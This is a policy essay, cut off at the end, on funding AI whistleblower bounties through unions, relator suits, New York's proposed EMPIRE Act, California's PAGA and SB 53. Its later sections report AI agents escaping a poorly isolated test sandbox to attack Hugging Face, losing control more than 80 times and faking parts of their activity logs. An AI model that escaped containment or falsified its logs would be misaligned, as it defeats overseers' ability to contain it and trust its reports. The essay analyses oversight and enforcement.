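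A union's name on the report would do little to hide Ruth. If only four people at her company could have noticed the missing test, her managers would suspect those four. Telling the union could also put her at legal risk, because neither California's SB 53 nor the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act lists unions among the parties staff can safely report to. Trade secrets law protects confidential disclosures to a lawyer, so Ruth would be safer giving her documents to the union's lawyer than to a union official.

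### Unions at AI developers

In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% in other occupations, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). The most advanced effort to unionise a frontier developer is in London, at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory.

In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, which would require the company to bargain with the union, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). Only union members voted, so the result does not show what other staff think. The organisers object mainly to military uses of Google's AI. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's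 *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. An employee told The National that the company had ignored petitions signed by hundreds of staff.

Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed, and on 12 November the Communication Workers Union and another union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles recognition disputes, to trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). DeepMind says it has acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. On 1 December, Steinhorn reported that a vote covering about 1,200 employees was coming soon.

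Even if the unions win, they may get little say over safety. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind argues staff can negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, and Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions. A recognised union could also appoint safety representatives to inspect the workplace, but they deal with hazards to staff, not risks a model might pose to the public. Britain's reward schemes cover cartels and tax, so the unions would have no bounty to claim.

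The DeepMind campaign may still make reporting easier. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who took part in it, resigned and published her employment contract, which barred staff from criticising DeepMind for the rest of their lives. According to Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the organisers, the company is looking to amend those contracts retroactively. OpenAI dropped a similar rule after bad publicity in 2024. A union could negotiate such a change for all staff without anyone having to resign first.

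Elsewhere in the industry, organising has barely begun. Another British union, Prospect, has won the right to speak to Google's UK staff about joining (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union has existed since 2021, but Google's parent company does not bargain with it. One DeepMind organiser told Steinhorn that some staff at Anthropic were becoming interested, though this is second-hand.

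Unions are much stronger among workers who use AI that their employer has bought. National Nurses United says it has more than 200,000 members, and the Teamsters represent about 300,000 workers at the delivery company UPS. Unions therefore have a more immediate opportunity at companies that deploy AI than at companies that develop it.

### What American law lets a union do now

A union can ask OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, to inspect a site if the union believes a breach of a safety standard threatens physical harm or workers are in imminent danger. A union official can sign the request, and OSHA will keep workers' names from the employer if asked. If OSHA finds reasonable grounds for the request, it must inspect, and a workers' representative may accompany the inspector.

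OSHA has no standard for AI, so a complaint about warehouse robots would often rely on the employer's general duty to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. That duty protects employees, so it would not cover the triage software, which endangers patients, or Ruth's missing test.

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector workers the right to act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It doesn't cover supervisors, so an engineer who manages a safety team may have no protection under it. The complaint must also concern the workers' own interests. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that it did not protect two nurses who had called a state hotline because their nursing home was dangerously hot for residents. The Board reasoned that the nurses had called for the residents'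 sake rather than their own.

Nurses who complain about triage software would therefore be safer if they also said how it affects their work, for example that managers discipline them for overriding it. AI staff who object to a customer have the same problem. The National reports that Google fired 28 employees in 2024 over protests against a contract with the Israeli government. To rely on the Act, workers in that position would have to connect their protest to their own working conditions.

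A recognised union can do more, because the employer must bargain with it over pay, hours and working conditions, including safety, and must hand over the information it needs to do so. A warehouse union could ask for injury records from before and after the company introduced new robots. If the employer says the data contain trade secrets, it must still negotiate over how to share what the union needs. An employer generally does not have to bargain over which products it sells, so a union at Ruth's company could not insist on delaying a model's release.

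A union can also write protections into the contract. If a hospital agrees that nurses may override software and then punishes a nurse for doing so, the union can file a grievance and take it to an arbitrator, who may order the hospital to withdraw the punishment. But grievances and Labor Board cases lead to remedies such as reinstatement and back pay, not government fines that could fund a bounty.

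### Unions that have sued as relators

The False Claims Act already offers a union money, because courts have accepted unions as relators.

In the clearest example, an official of Local 98 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, in Philadelphia, suspected that the contractor Farfield was winning government work with low bids because it planned to give electricians' jobs to less-skilled, lower-paid workers. Federal rules required Farfield to pay the going rate for each type of work and to certify that it had. TAF's *With Infrastructure Investments, Whistleblowers Needed to Combat Potential Wage Theft* credits the union itself with uncovering the fraud.

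The Justice Department declined to join the suit, but the union won, and an appeals court upheld a judgment of $1,055,320, according to Justia's *International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers v. Farfield Co* (2021). The union received 30% of the judgment ($316,596), and Farfield also had to pay about $1.43 million for the union's legal fees and costs. If the union spent that much on the case, it would have lost about $1.1 million without the fee award.

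The union also had to wait about 12 years for the case to get through the appeal. The docket number in the United States District Court, E.D. Pennsylvania's *United States v. Farfield Company* (2019) shows that the suit dates from 2009. Few individual workers could have kept a suit going that long.

Other unions have had mixed results. In 1999 an appeals court revived a California plumbers' union's suit over wages on public projects. In 2016 a sheet metal workers' union lost a case about roofing work at a veterans' hospital because it could not show that the contractor had knowingly made false claims.

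All three suits concerned construction pay, which unions know well. A similar AI case might involve a federal contractor whose software records electricians' hours as labourers' hours. If managers learn of the error and keep certifying the payroll, the union could bring much the same suit as Local 98 did. A union of AI engineers could also bring Ruth's suit over the invented safety test, but it would have no special advantage in proving that the claim was false or mattered to the agency.

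### New York's EMPIRE Act

New York legislators have proposed a much wider right to sue. The New York State Senate's *Empowering People in Rights Enforcement (EMPIRE) Worker Protection Act* (2026) would let workers and unions collect penalties on the state's behalf when a private employer breaks labour law. The bill allows four kinds of relator:

- an employee whom the breach affected
- a whistleblower, meaning a current or former employee or contractor with independent knowledge of the breach
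- a union that either of them chooses to sue on their behalf
- a union that the state appoints as its "organizational deputy"

The relator would first send written notice, with a $75 fee, to the state's labour commissioner and attorney general, and wait 60 days. During that time the state could take over the case. If it prosecuted the breach itself or issued a citation for it, the relator could not sue. Otherwise she could go to court, and the state could still join later if a judge found good cause.

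A worker who chose a union as relator could keep her name confidential, although the notice to the state must include it. However, the union would have "sole discretion" to reveal her name if it decided the case required it, so she should settle that question with the union before she agrees.

Where the law sets no other penalty, the employer would owe $500 per affected employee, per pay period, per violation. The amount would rise with the minimum wage from 2027. A court could reduce the total only if the employer showed it was unjust, oppressive or confiscatory. The relator's side would receive 40% of the penalties, or 30% if the state took over the case. The rest would fund the state's labour enforcement.

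Suppose a warehouse company installs AI software that sets each worker's pace, and the software leaves 2,000 staff no time for legally required meal breaks for a year, or 26 two-week pay periods. If the $500 penalty applies, the company owes 2,000 × 26 × $500, or $26 million. The relator's 40% share is $10.4 million and the state keeps $15.6 million.

The bill would require a union that brought this case to distribute the entire $10.4 million to the affected employees. The union could recover only its reasonable legal fees and the costs of acting as relator. If the money were divided equally, each worker would receive $5,200, or $3,900 if the state had taken over the case.

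An individual relator would also receive a service award of $5,000 to $20,000 for winning relief for other employees, unless the penalties came to less than $20,000. For a warehouse worker who might lose $10,000, or three months' pay, the $5,200 and a full service award would be worth the risk if he had at least a 40% chance of winning. For an engineer who might lose $2 million, a full service award would cover only 1% of the loss.

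A whistleblower who was not herself affected would do even worse by using a union. Suppose an engineer at the software supplier knows that the warehouse company chose the pace after seeing that it left no time for breaks. She may receive a service award if she sues, but she gets nothing if she stays anonymous and lets the union sue, because the service award goes only to individual relators and the penalties go to the affected employees. Legislators could fix this by letting courts grant a service award to the person who supplied the evidence.

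#### Which AI harms it would cover

The warehouse workers have a claim only because the software caused their employer to break labour law. If the software had set an exhausting pace but left time for breaks and caused no other labour violation, the union could not have sued over the pace, even if injuries had risen.

The bill's long list of enforceable provisions includes wages, meal breaks, New York's limits on warehouse quotas and section 200 of the labour law, which requires employers to keep workplaces reasonably safe. Section 200 looks useful for AI that endangers staff, but employers would argue that federal safety law overrides it. New York's federally approved safety programme would not solve this, because it covers only public employees and the bill does not allow suits against government agencies.

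The list also includes the state's general whistleblower statute. If Ruth worked in New York and her employer fired her for reporting a danger to the public, she or a union could sue over the firing. The penalty would be small because it would cover only one employee. Neither she nor the union could sue over the missing test itself, because it would not break labour law.

Legislators could bring AI under the EMPIRE Act quite easily, because it would automatically cover any worker protection they later added to the labour law, unless they chose to exclude it. For example, if they required hospitals to let nurses override AI, nurses' unions at private hospitals could enforce that rule. Unions probably could not enforce a reporting duty, because the act would bar suits over most failures to file reports with an agency. In August 2026, supporters were urging Governor Hochul to sign a bill that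 would create such a duty by making private employers report how AI affects their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

#### Its prospects

The Senate bill had 31 sponsors, all Democrats, but it died in the Labor Committee after its introduction in April 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09821* (2026). A version from the 2021–22 session also stalled in that committee, according to Open States' *S 12* (2021). Supporters would have to reintroduce the bill in 2027. They include Senator Andrew Gounardes and, according to the New York State Assembly's *Empowering People in Rights Enforcement (EMPIRE) Worker Protection Act* (2025), Assemblymember Alex Bores, who together sponsored the RAISE Act on frontier AI. But the bill would not enforce the RAISE Act, which is not part of the labour law.

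Diez's main argument for the bill is that New York lacks the staff to enforce its labour laws. The state had more than 300 labour inspectors in 1966, but at the end of 2017 it had 115 investigators for 16,400 open cases. His network estimates that the bill would bring in $103.6 million a year once lawyers and unions were used to it. The estimate comes from an advocate of the bill, though it draws on California's experience with a similar law.

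### California's Private Attorneys General Act

Since 2004, California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) has let employees sue for labour-law penalties on the state's behalf. According to Diez, it generated an average of $98 million a year between the 2016 and 2022 financial years, and $209 million in 2022 alone. He says the money has helped California employ one labour-enforcement official for every 31,644 workers, compared with one for every 72,883 in New York.

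A union cannot sue under PAGA. In 2009 the California Supreme Court ruled against a transit union that had sued bus companies over missed breaks. The court held that the law lets only an "aggrieved employee" sue and that workers cannot transfer that right to their union. A union can find a willing member and pay for her lawyer, but the member must be the plaintiff.

In 2024 business groups backed a ballot measure to repeal PAGA, arguing that it enriched lawyers more than workers. They withdrew it in return for a reform, which the governor signed that July. Before the reform, a worker who had suffered one violation could sue over others. Now she must have personally suffered each type of violation she sues over, with an exception for clients of some non-profit legal groups. The reform also raised employees' share of penalties from 25% to 35%. For employers that take all reasonable steps to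 obey the law, it capped penalties at 15% of the full amount if they took those steps before the complaint, and 30% if they did so within 60 days after it.

The table applies both laws to the 2,000 warehouse workers.

| | EMPIRE Act (proposed) | PAGA after the 2024 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Can a union sue? | Yes, if a worker chooses it or the state appoints it | No |
| Usual penalty per employee, per pay period | $500 | $100 |
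| Total for 2,000 staff over 26 pay periods | $26 million | $5.2 million, or $780,000 with the 15% cap |
| Workers' share | 40%, or 30% if the state takes over | 35% |
| Amount per worker | $5,200, or $3,900 if the state takes over | $910, or about $137 with the cap |

The cap gives California companies a reason to check their software before anyone complains, which may prevent more harm than penalizing them afterward. But $137 is unlikely to persuade a warehouse worker to put his name on a lawsuit.

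### What unions have complained about

Unions and workers' groups have often objected to AI at work, but few of their complaints have led to a penalty that could have funded a bounty.

Nurses have raised the most direct safety concerns. In a 2024 survey of about 2,300 nurses by National Nurses United, half said their employer used software to rate how ill patients were, and more than two-thirds of those said its ratings did not match their own assessments. The union chose whom to ask, so the survey does not show how often the software is wrong. In April 2024, members of its California affiliate protested outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco against what they called untested technology. Kaiser replied that its AI tools did not replace clinicians' judgement. The nurses protested but did not file a legal complaint, so no regulator had to decide who was right.

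Warehouse workers have had more success, because California limits the quotas their employers can set. In 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for roughly 59,000 violations at two warehouses. The commissioner said the company had failed to give workers written notice of their quotas, which investigators could check much more easily than whether the pace was unsafe. The Warehouse Worker Resource Center, a non-profit that organises warehouse workers, helped with the investigation. Amazon denied having fixed quotas and appealed. A 30% award would have been worth about $1.8 million if the fine survived the appeal.

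In 2023, helpline staff at the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, voted to form a union. The charity then announced that it would close the helpline but keep offering a chatbot called Tessa. The union filed charges of unlawful retaliation and warned that a chatbot could not replace people. In late May, an activist showed that Tessa was advising users to cut calories, which is dangerous for people with eating disorders, and the charity withdrew it by the end of the month. The union had been right about the risk, but its legal charge was about the treatment of staff. A Labor Board ruling in its favour could have restored their jobs but would not have fined the charity for the chatbot's advice.

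At Commonwealth Bank in Australia, the dispute was over whether the AI worked as well as managers said. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because a voice bot had reduced calls. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising and that managers were offering staff overtime, and it took the bank to the national workplace tribunal. The bank reversed the cuts in August and apologised. The union had collected evidence from staff that contradicted the company's account of its AI, much as Ruth's evidence contradicts her employer's account. The union did not need a bounty because its members stood to keep their jobs.

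Unions also use safety arguments to protect jobs. The Teamsters backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human in heavy self-driving trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The union said that driverless trucks endangered the public, but it would have wanted drivers in the trucks even if driverless trucks were safe. A regulator should therefore judge a union's report by its evidence, as the courts did in Local 98's case, where the union wanted the work for its own members but Farfield had still made false claims.

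### How to divide an award

The False Claims Act does not require a union to share its award, so Local 98 could keep the $316,596. Federal law does, however, require union officers to use union money for the benefit of the union and its members. The EMPIRE Act instead gives the entire award to affected employees.

Neither rule suits a report about danger to the public. Suppose Ruth belonged to a union of 1,200 people, and a future law let the union claim a $3 million award for her report. An equal division would give each member $2,500. That is less than three days' pay for Ruth, who would bear most of the risk of being identified. If the whole award went to the union, she would get nothing unless it chose to pay her.

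A better rule would reserve most of the award for the members who supplied the evidence, and let the union keep enough to cover its costs and a legal defence fund. With a 70% share, Ruth would receive $2.1 million and the union $900,000. The agency could pay her directly, so she would not depend on the union's officers.

Some programmes, such as the SEC's, pay only individuals, so a union could not claim a share of the bounty from the agency. Its lawyer could still file a joint tip for several engineers, and a member could donate part of her award to the union.

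### Bargaining pressure, conflicts and cheap settlements

Employers would object that a union could use the threat of a bounty claim in bargaining. A week before the warehouse workers' contract expires, their union might tell the company that it will file a claim for $26 million unless wages rise by 6%. If the company agrees, the members get their raise, the state collects no penalty, and the software may keep denying them breaks.

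The EMPIRE Act deals with part of this problem. Once a relator has given notice of a claim, the state or a court must approve any settlement, but no one reviews a deal made before the notice. The bill also prevents employers from using private agreements to take away workers' right to sue, so any of the 2,000 workers could still sue a company that bought the union's silence. The exception is a union contract that provides another forum for enforcing the same rights, including penalties. A union might accept such a contract in return for better pay.

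An agency award programme leaves less room for such bargaining, because the union cannot withdraw a tip once the regulator has it. Unions at AI developers may not need a bounty to put pressure on their employer. A DeepMind employee told The National that staff would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini, Google's main AI model. Such a strike could cost Google more than many fines under state AI laws.

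A union also represents members whose interests differ. The engineer who deleted a test result and the colleague who reported him may both belong to it, and American law requires a union to represent everyone in its bargaining unit fairly. Members may also fear that a large fine will cost them their jobs. A whistleblower therefore needs to be able to report to the regulator without the union's permission. The EMPIRE Act allows this, but it lets the state replace her with a union as relator after she has given notice. The bill does not guarantee her a service award if that happens.

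Cheap settlements may be the most serious risk, because they can benefit the union's lawyers more than its members. If the warehouse company settled the $26 million claim for $2 million in penalties and paid $1 million in legal fees, the workers' 40% share of the penalties would be $800,000, or $400 each instead of $5,200. The lawyers would be paid in full without risking a trial. In Local 98's case, the legal fees were nearly four times the union's award.

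The EMPIRE Act requires a settlement to be "fair, reasonable and adequate", but an official with hundreds of other cases may accept the parties' claim that it is without checking. Legislators could strengthen the review by requiring the union to publish the proposed terms, including legal fees, and letting affected workers object before approval. In unsafe AI cases, the reviewer should also check that the company has fixed or withdrawn the system, since a settlement that only pays the workers would leave the system dangerous.

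## What would an enforcer have to prove, and how could the scheme be abused?

An enforcer must prove a case before anyone earns a bounty, whether the tip comes from a union or a single engineer. Ruth's missing test is fairly easy to prove, but a danger that something may go wrong next month is harder. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from a danger of that kind, because OpenAI was testing models in an environment that was not properly isolated.

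Suppose an insider at a similar company had seen the problem first. Nadia is a security engineer at a large frontier developer in California. In early June she finds that the environment where the company measures its newest model's hacking skills is poorly isolated from the internet. She tells her manager, who thinks the risk is small and keeps the test running. A week later, before anything has gone wrong, she reports it to the state attorney general.

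### Which law the company broke

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits the term to deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model or its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some kinds of deception by a model, so it does not cover a badly isolated test.

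Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told legislators in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording is a little narrower than that, since it excuses deception only during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was measuring hacking skill, and outside investigators found that its AI agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A state lawyer could argue that this was deception the law covers, but would also have to show that it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

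Nadia has a better case under two other parts of SB 53. A large developer must comply with its own published safety framework, which must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. If the framework promises isolated tests, the company breaks the law by running this one. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about following the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Once Nadia has warned her manager, the company will struggle to claim good faith. But if the framework promises only "appropriate safeguards", the state has a much weaker case.

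The state can also use older laws, as it did when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls this the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. Bonta brought one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove deception, the state must show that the company's statements were likely to mislead the public. It does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone, which makes the standard easier to meet than the one for securities fraud.

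His other claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, something that harms a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Judges would probably find this argument more convincing after an attack than in June, when Nadia made her report. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on either claim.

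Other laws would help Nadia less. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally break into computers, so it would not cover a developer that isolated a test badly. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks and secure their systems, but it generally does not cover research and testing before a company puts a model on the market.

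### What the evidence would have to show

To win under SB 53, the state would have to prove that the environment was poorly isolated while the test ran and that the company had promised better isolation. Proof that people in authority knew of the problem would defeat the good-faith defence. Nadia can point to the environment's setup records, the framework's wording, her warning and her manager's reply.

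Outsiders struggle to get this kind of evidence. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October and asked anyone with information about similar incidents to contact his office, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that by the time he sued, OpenAI had sent only some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

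The independent investigation was also limited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, and that the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. So it is still unclear what the company knew and when. An employee who had raised the alarm in June could help establish this with a dated email.

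It would be harder to prove that the isolation was inadequate. Most test environments need some connection to other systems, and the company could call an expert to testify that the remaining risk was reasonable. The state's expert could rebut this more easily if Nadia showed that the environment fell short of the company's own internal standard. Hindsight might also influence a judge, since weak isolation looks much worse after an attack. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A warning written in June would support that claim better than an expert opinion written afterwards.

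### Who could judge the report

Nadia could send her report to several agencies, but none of them combines technical skill, power over safety and the ability to act quickly.

| Agency | What it could do with Nadia's report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Subpoena records and sue under SB 53 or consumer law | Has only recently begun hiring technical staff |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receive reports of critical safety incidents and pass them on | Nadia has no incident to report, and the office cannot sue for the fine |
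| Securities and Exchange Commission | Investigate if the company misled investors about its testing | Has no authority over safety itself |
| Federal Trade Commission | Order the company to stop deceiving customers | Usually cannot fine a company for a first deception |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US Commerce Department) | Test the model, if the developer agrees | Cannot fine anyone |
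| European Commission's AI Office | Demand documents, evaluate models on the market and seek fines | Has limited reach over unreleased models |

The California attorney general is the best choice for Nadia, because SB 53 protects staff who report to him and he can enforce the law. In late 2025 his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The AI Office is larger. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, including technology specialists, according to the Commission, though most of its staff do not investigate companies. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a model that poses a serious risk across the EU, even if nobody has shown a breach.

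The SEC receives far more tips than it has people to read them. If its 30 to 50 reviewers had divided the 2024 tips equally, each would have handled 500 to 830, or two to three every working day. That would leave a few hours per tip, which is too little time to assess Nadia's report properly.

An AI regulator would receive far fewer tips, but each would need more skilled attention. If it got 300 a year, and 30 of them deserved a technical check that took one specialist three weeks, the checks would take 90 weeks of work, or about two full-time specialists. Lawsuits take more people. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta.

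The regulator would therefore need only a small technical team, but it would have to recruit people who could earn several times as much at a frontier developer. It could hire experts from independent testing organisations for particular cases, but those organisations rely on developers for access to models, so some might be reluctant to help build a case against a developer.

A bigger problem is that enforcement could come too late. Bonta sued about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is quick for a case of this size, but Nadia's company could lose control of its model within days. None of the American agencies in the table can halt a test without the company's consent or a court order. A law could let the attorney general order a short pause, perhaps of ten days, while a specialist checks a credible warning. The company could ask a judge to lift the pause.

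### What the penalty would be, and what Nadia would get

Nadia would receive nothing today, but suppose California offered her 30% of whatever it collected. If the state proved that the company had broken its framework and made a false statement about it, SB 53 would allow a fine of up to $2 million, and she would receive up to $600,000.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The two named defendants are OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its main company. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation by both defendants, 80 of them would bring $400,000 in penalties, and a 30% award would be $120,000.

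The total would be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had charged $1,250 for each communication. If a court found that two defendants had each sent 10,000 misleading messages, the maximum penalty would be $50 million and a 30% award would be $15 million. Nadia's award would therefore depend much more on how the court counted violations than on whether her share was 20% or 30%.

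Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A bounty law would have to specify whether surrendered profits count towards an award.

A bounty tied to the penalty would therefore pay Nadia least when her report does the most good. If the state acts on her warning in June and the company isolates the environment the next day, there is no attack, and the company may face a small fine or none. If everyone ignores her, the model attacks dozens of organisations and the penalty grows. The fixed payment discussed earlier would correct this.

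### Four triggers for payment

A legislature could pay whistleblowers for exposing a breach of a statute, a breach of the company's published framework, a failure to act on a known danger, or actual harm.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How easy it is to prove | Would Nadia's June report qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a statute | Skipped tests, missing records, false statements | Dangers the legislature did not foresee | Easy if the rule is specific | Only if a law required isolation |
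| Breach of the published framework | Broken promises about testing and security | Companies that promise little | Depends on the wording | Yes, if the framework promised isolation |
| Failure to act on a known danger | Warnings that managers ignored | Dangers that nobody raised with managers | Hard | Yes |
| Actual harm | Accidents and attacks, including ones nobody foresaw | Near misses, and dangers that someone stops in time | Easy to show the harm, harder to show who caused it | No |

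A statute is easiest to enforce if it requires something an investigator can check. For example, it could require a developer to have someone outside the testing team inspect the environment before each dangerous test, and to keep a signed record. The state would then only have to show that the record was missing. But a company could satisfy such a rule with a careless inspection, and technical rules go out of date. California will review SB 53 every year from 2027, but the review is limited to the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers, so new rules on testing would need a new law.

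Paying for breaches of the framework avoids this problem, because developers know their own systems and can update their promises. But developers also choose the framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without following its own framework. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Outsiders could read the framework but could not see how OpenAI's staff had interpreted it, whereas an insider might have messages showing that managers knew what it required.

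A company can also change its promises. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reason for it, so the state would have to find out which version applied on the day of Nadia's test. *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) raises a more basic objection to a draft report for California, which seemed to protect staff who reported a danger only if it broke company policy. It warns that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. A bounty would add to the incentive to keep policies weak, much as the existing rewards for exposing fraud do, unless the state set a minimum that every framework must promise.

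The third trigger, failure to act on a known danger, suits Nadia's case best, and the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act defines one kind of violation similarly. The state would have to prove that the danger was serious, that someone with authority knew about it, and that the response was inadequate. Nadia's email proves that her manager knew. SB 53 may help prove that more senior people knew, because it requires large developers to share reports from their internal channel with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

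Managers might respond by discouraging staff from putting warnings in writing. A legislature could reduce this by also penalizing companies for dangers they should have known about. It could make a company's response easier to judge by requiring a written answer to every serious safety warning within, say, seven days. Nadia's employer would then have broken the law if it kept testing without answering her, and the state could prove that without expert witnesses.

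Harm is easy to recognise, and it is the only trigger that covers dangers nobody anticipated. But under that trigger, Nadia would earn a bounty only if her warning failed. The threshold also matters. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that no frontier company had met SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents when the law passed. A lower threshold, such as any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, would have included the Hugging Face attack, and the victim's records could help prove the access.

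It makes sense for a scheme to pay whistleblowers a share of the fine when a breach is proven, and a fixed sum when the company knew about a danger and ignored it. Harm works better as a reason to increase the fine than as a condition for paying a bounty.

### False and speculative reports

Nadia's claim is specific enough for an investigator to check. Suppose a colleague instead reports that the company will eventually lose control of its models. He may be sincere and even right, but no investigator can confirm it this year. The regulator should be free to use his report as background without owing him a bounty. Nadia might also be wrong, perhaps because another team had added a safeguard she did not know about. She would then receive no bounty but should keep her protection.

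An AI law should penalize deliberately false reports, and it could copy the chip-smuggling bill's oath and the SEC's bans on people who file frivolous claims. An AI regulator should also expect people to use chatbots to mass-produce plausible technical complaints. It can ask each person for details a chatbot could not know, such as a test's internal reference number or the names of people who attended a meeting. A real insider can usually supply these without handing over documents.

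Employees might also write alarming memos just to have something to report later. If managers received 50 warnings a week, they would have trouble finding Nadia's. The seven-day rule should therefore apply only to warnings that identify a specific system and danger, and a company should be able to answer repeated warnings once.

### Waiting for a larger penalty

A whistleblower who receives a share of the penalty has a reason to let the violations continue. Suppose each badly isolated test counts as a separate $1 million violation. If Nadia reports after one test, a 30% share is $300,000. If she waits until the fifth test, it is $1.5 million.

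The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, but a lower percentage may not be enough to discourage waiting. If the regulator cut her share to 10% for waiting, she would still receive $500,000 for five tests, more than the $300,000 for reporting promptly. The law should also exclude from the award calculation any violations that happened after she had enough evidence to report, apart from a short grace period to find a lawyer. Her late report would then earn 10% of $1 million, or $100,000.

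The regulator cannot always tell when an employee understood the problem. A rule about delay that is too strict could also deter someone who hesitated for months out of fear and now wants to speak. That employee should still receive the minimum share for the first violation, because a late report is better than none.

The risk that a colleague will report first is another reason not to wait. A researcher who alone knows about a flaw doesn't face that risk, so the limit on later violations matters most for her.

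### Going outside before telling the company

Companies object that bounties encourage staff to skip internal channels. The objection has some merit in Nadia's case, because her company could fix the environment in an afternoon, before the state finds someone to read her report. Someone who discovers a dangerous test needs to tell the people running it, whatever the effect on her award.

The SEC's 120-day window for people who report internally first is much too long while a dangerous model is running. Nadia should be able to tell her company and the state on the same day and receive a higher share for telling both. A legislature should not make internal reporting compulsory, because a manager who knows about the problem could use the warning to hide records or identify her. If it did, the rule would need exceptions like those in the vehicle safety programme.

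SB 53 already requires large developers to send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses their anonymous channel. A month is also too long in Nadia's case, but the updates would give her a written record of what the company did.

### Who should be paid

Nadia may have helped to build the environment she is reporting. Beri and Baker found that 20% to 33% of the whistleblowers in their sample had been complicit in the wrongdoing. Excluding everyone who took part would leave hardly anyone on a testing team able to claim, but ignoring participation would let the manager who ordered the test report the company and collect a share of the fine for his own decision.

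The SEC's rules offer a workable compromise. The SEC can reduce awards for people who took part in the misconduct, and when it calculates an award it excludes any sanction against a company that is based substantially on conduct the whistleblower directed, planned or started. An engineer who set up the environment on instructions could still receive money, but the manager who gave the instructions generally could not. A bounty does not grant immunity, so both could still face penalties.

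#### Several people reporting the same danger

If 20 engineers who use the same test environment all report it and split a $300,000 award equally, each receives $15,000, less than two weeks' pay for a median engineer at Anthropic. If the whole award goes to whoever files first, people will rush to file reports with little evidence, and a colleague who later supplies the decisive log will receive nothing.

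The SEC divides one award among claimants according to their contributions. An AI programme could reserve at least half for the first person whose report led to an investigation and divide the rest among those who added important evidence. This would reward speed while still giving others a reason to help. The total should not grow with the number of claimants, or colleagues could raise their combined award by filing separately.

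Outsiders may also have a claim to a bounty. Reuters reports that AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them. These researchers can give the government information it lacks, but a programme restricted to employees would not pay them.

#### Safety staff

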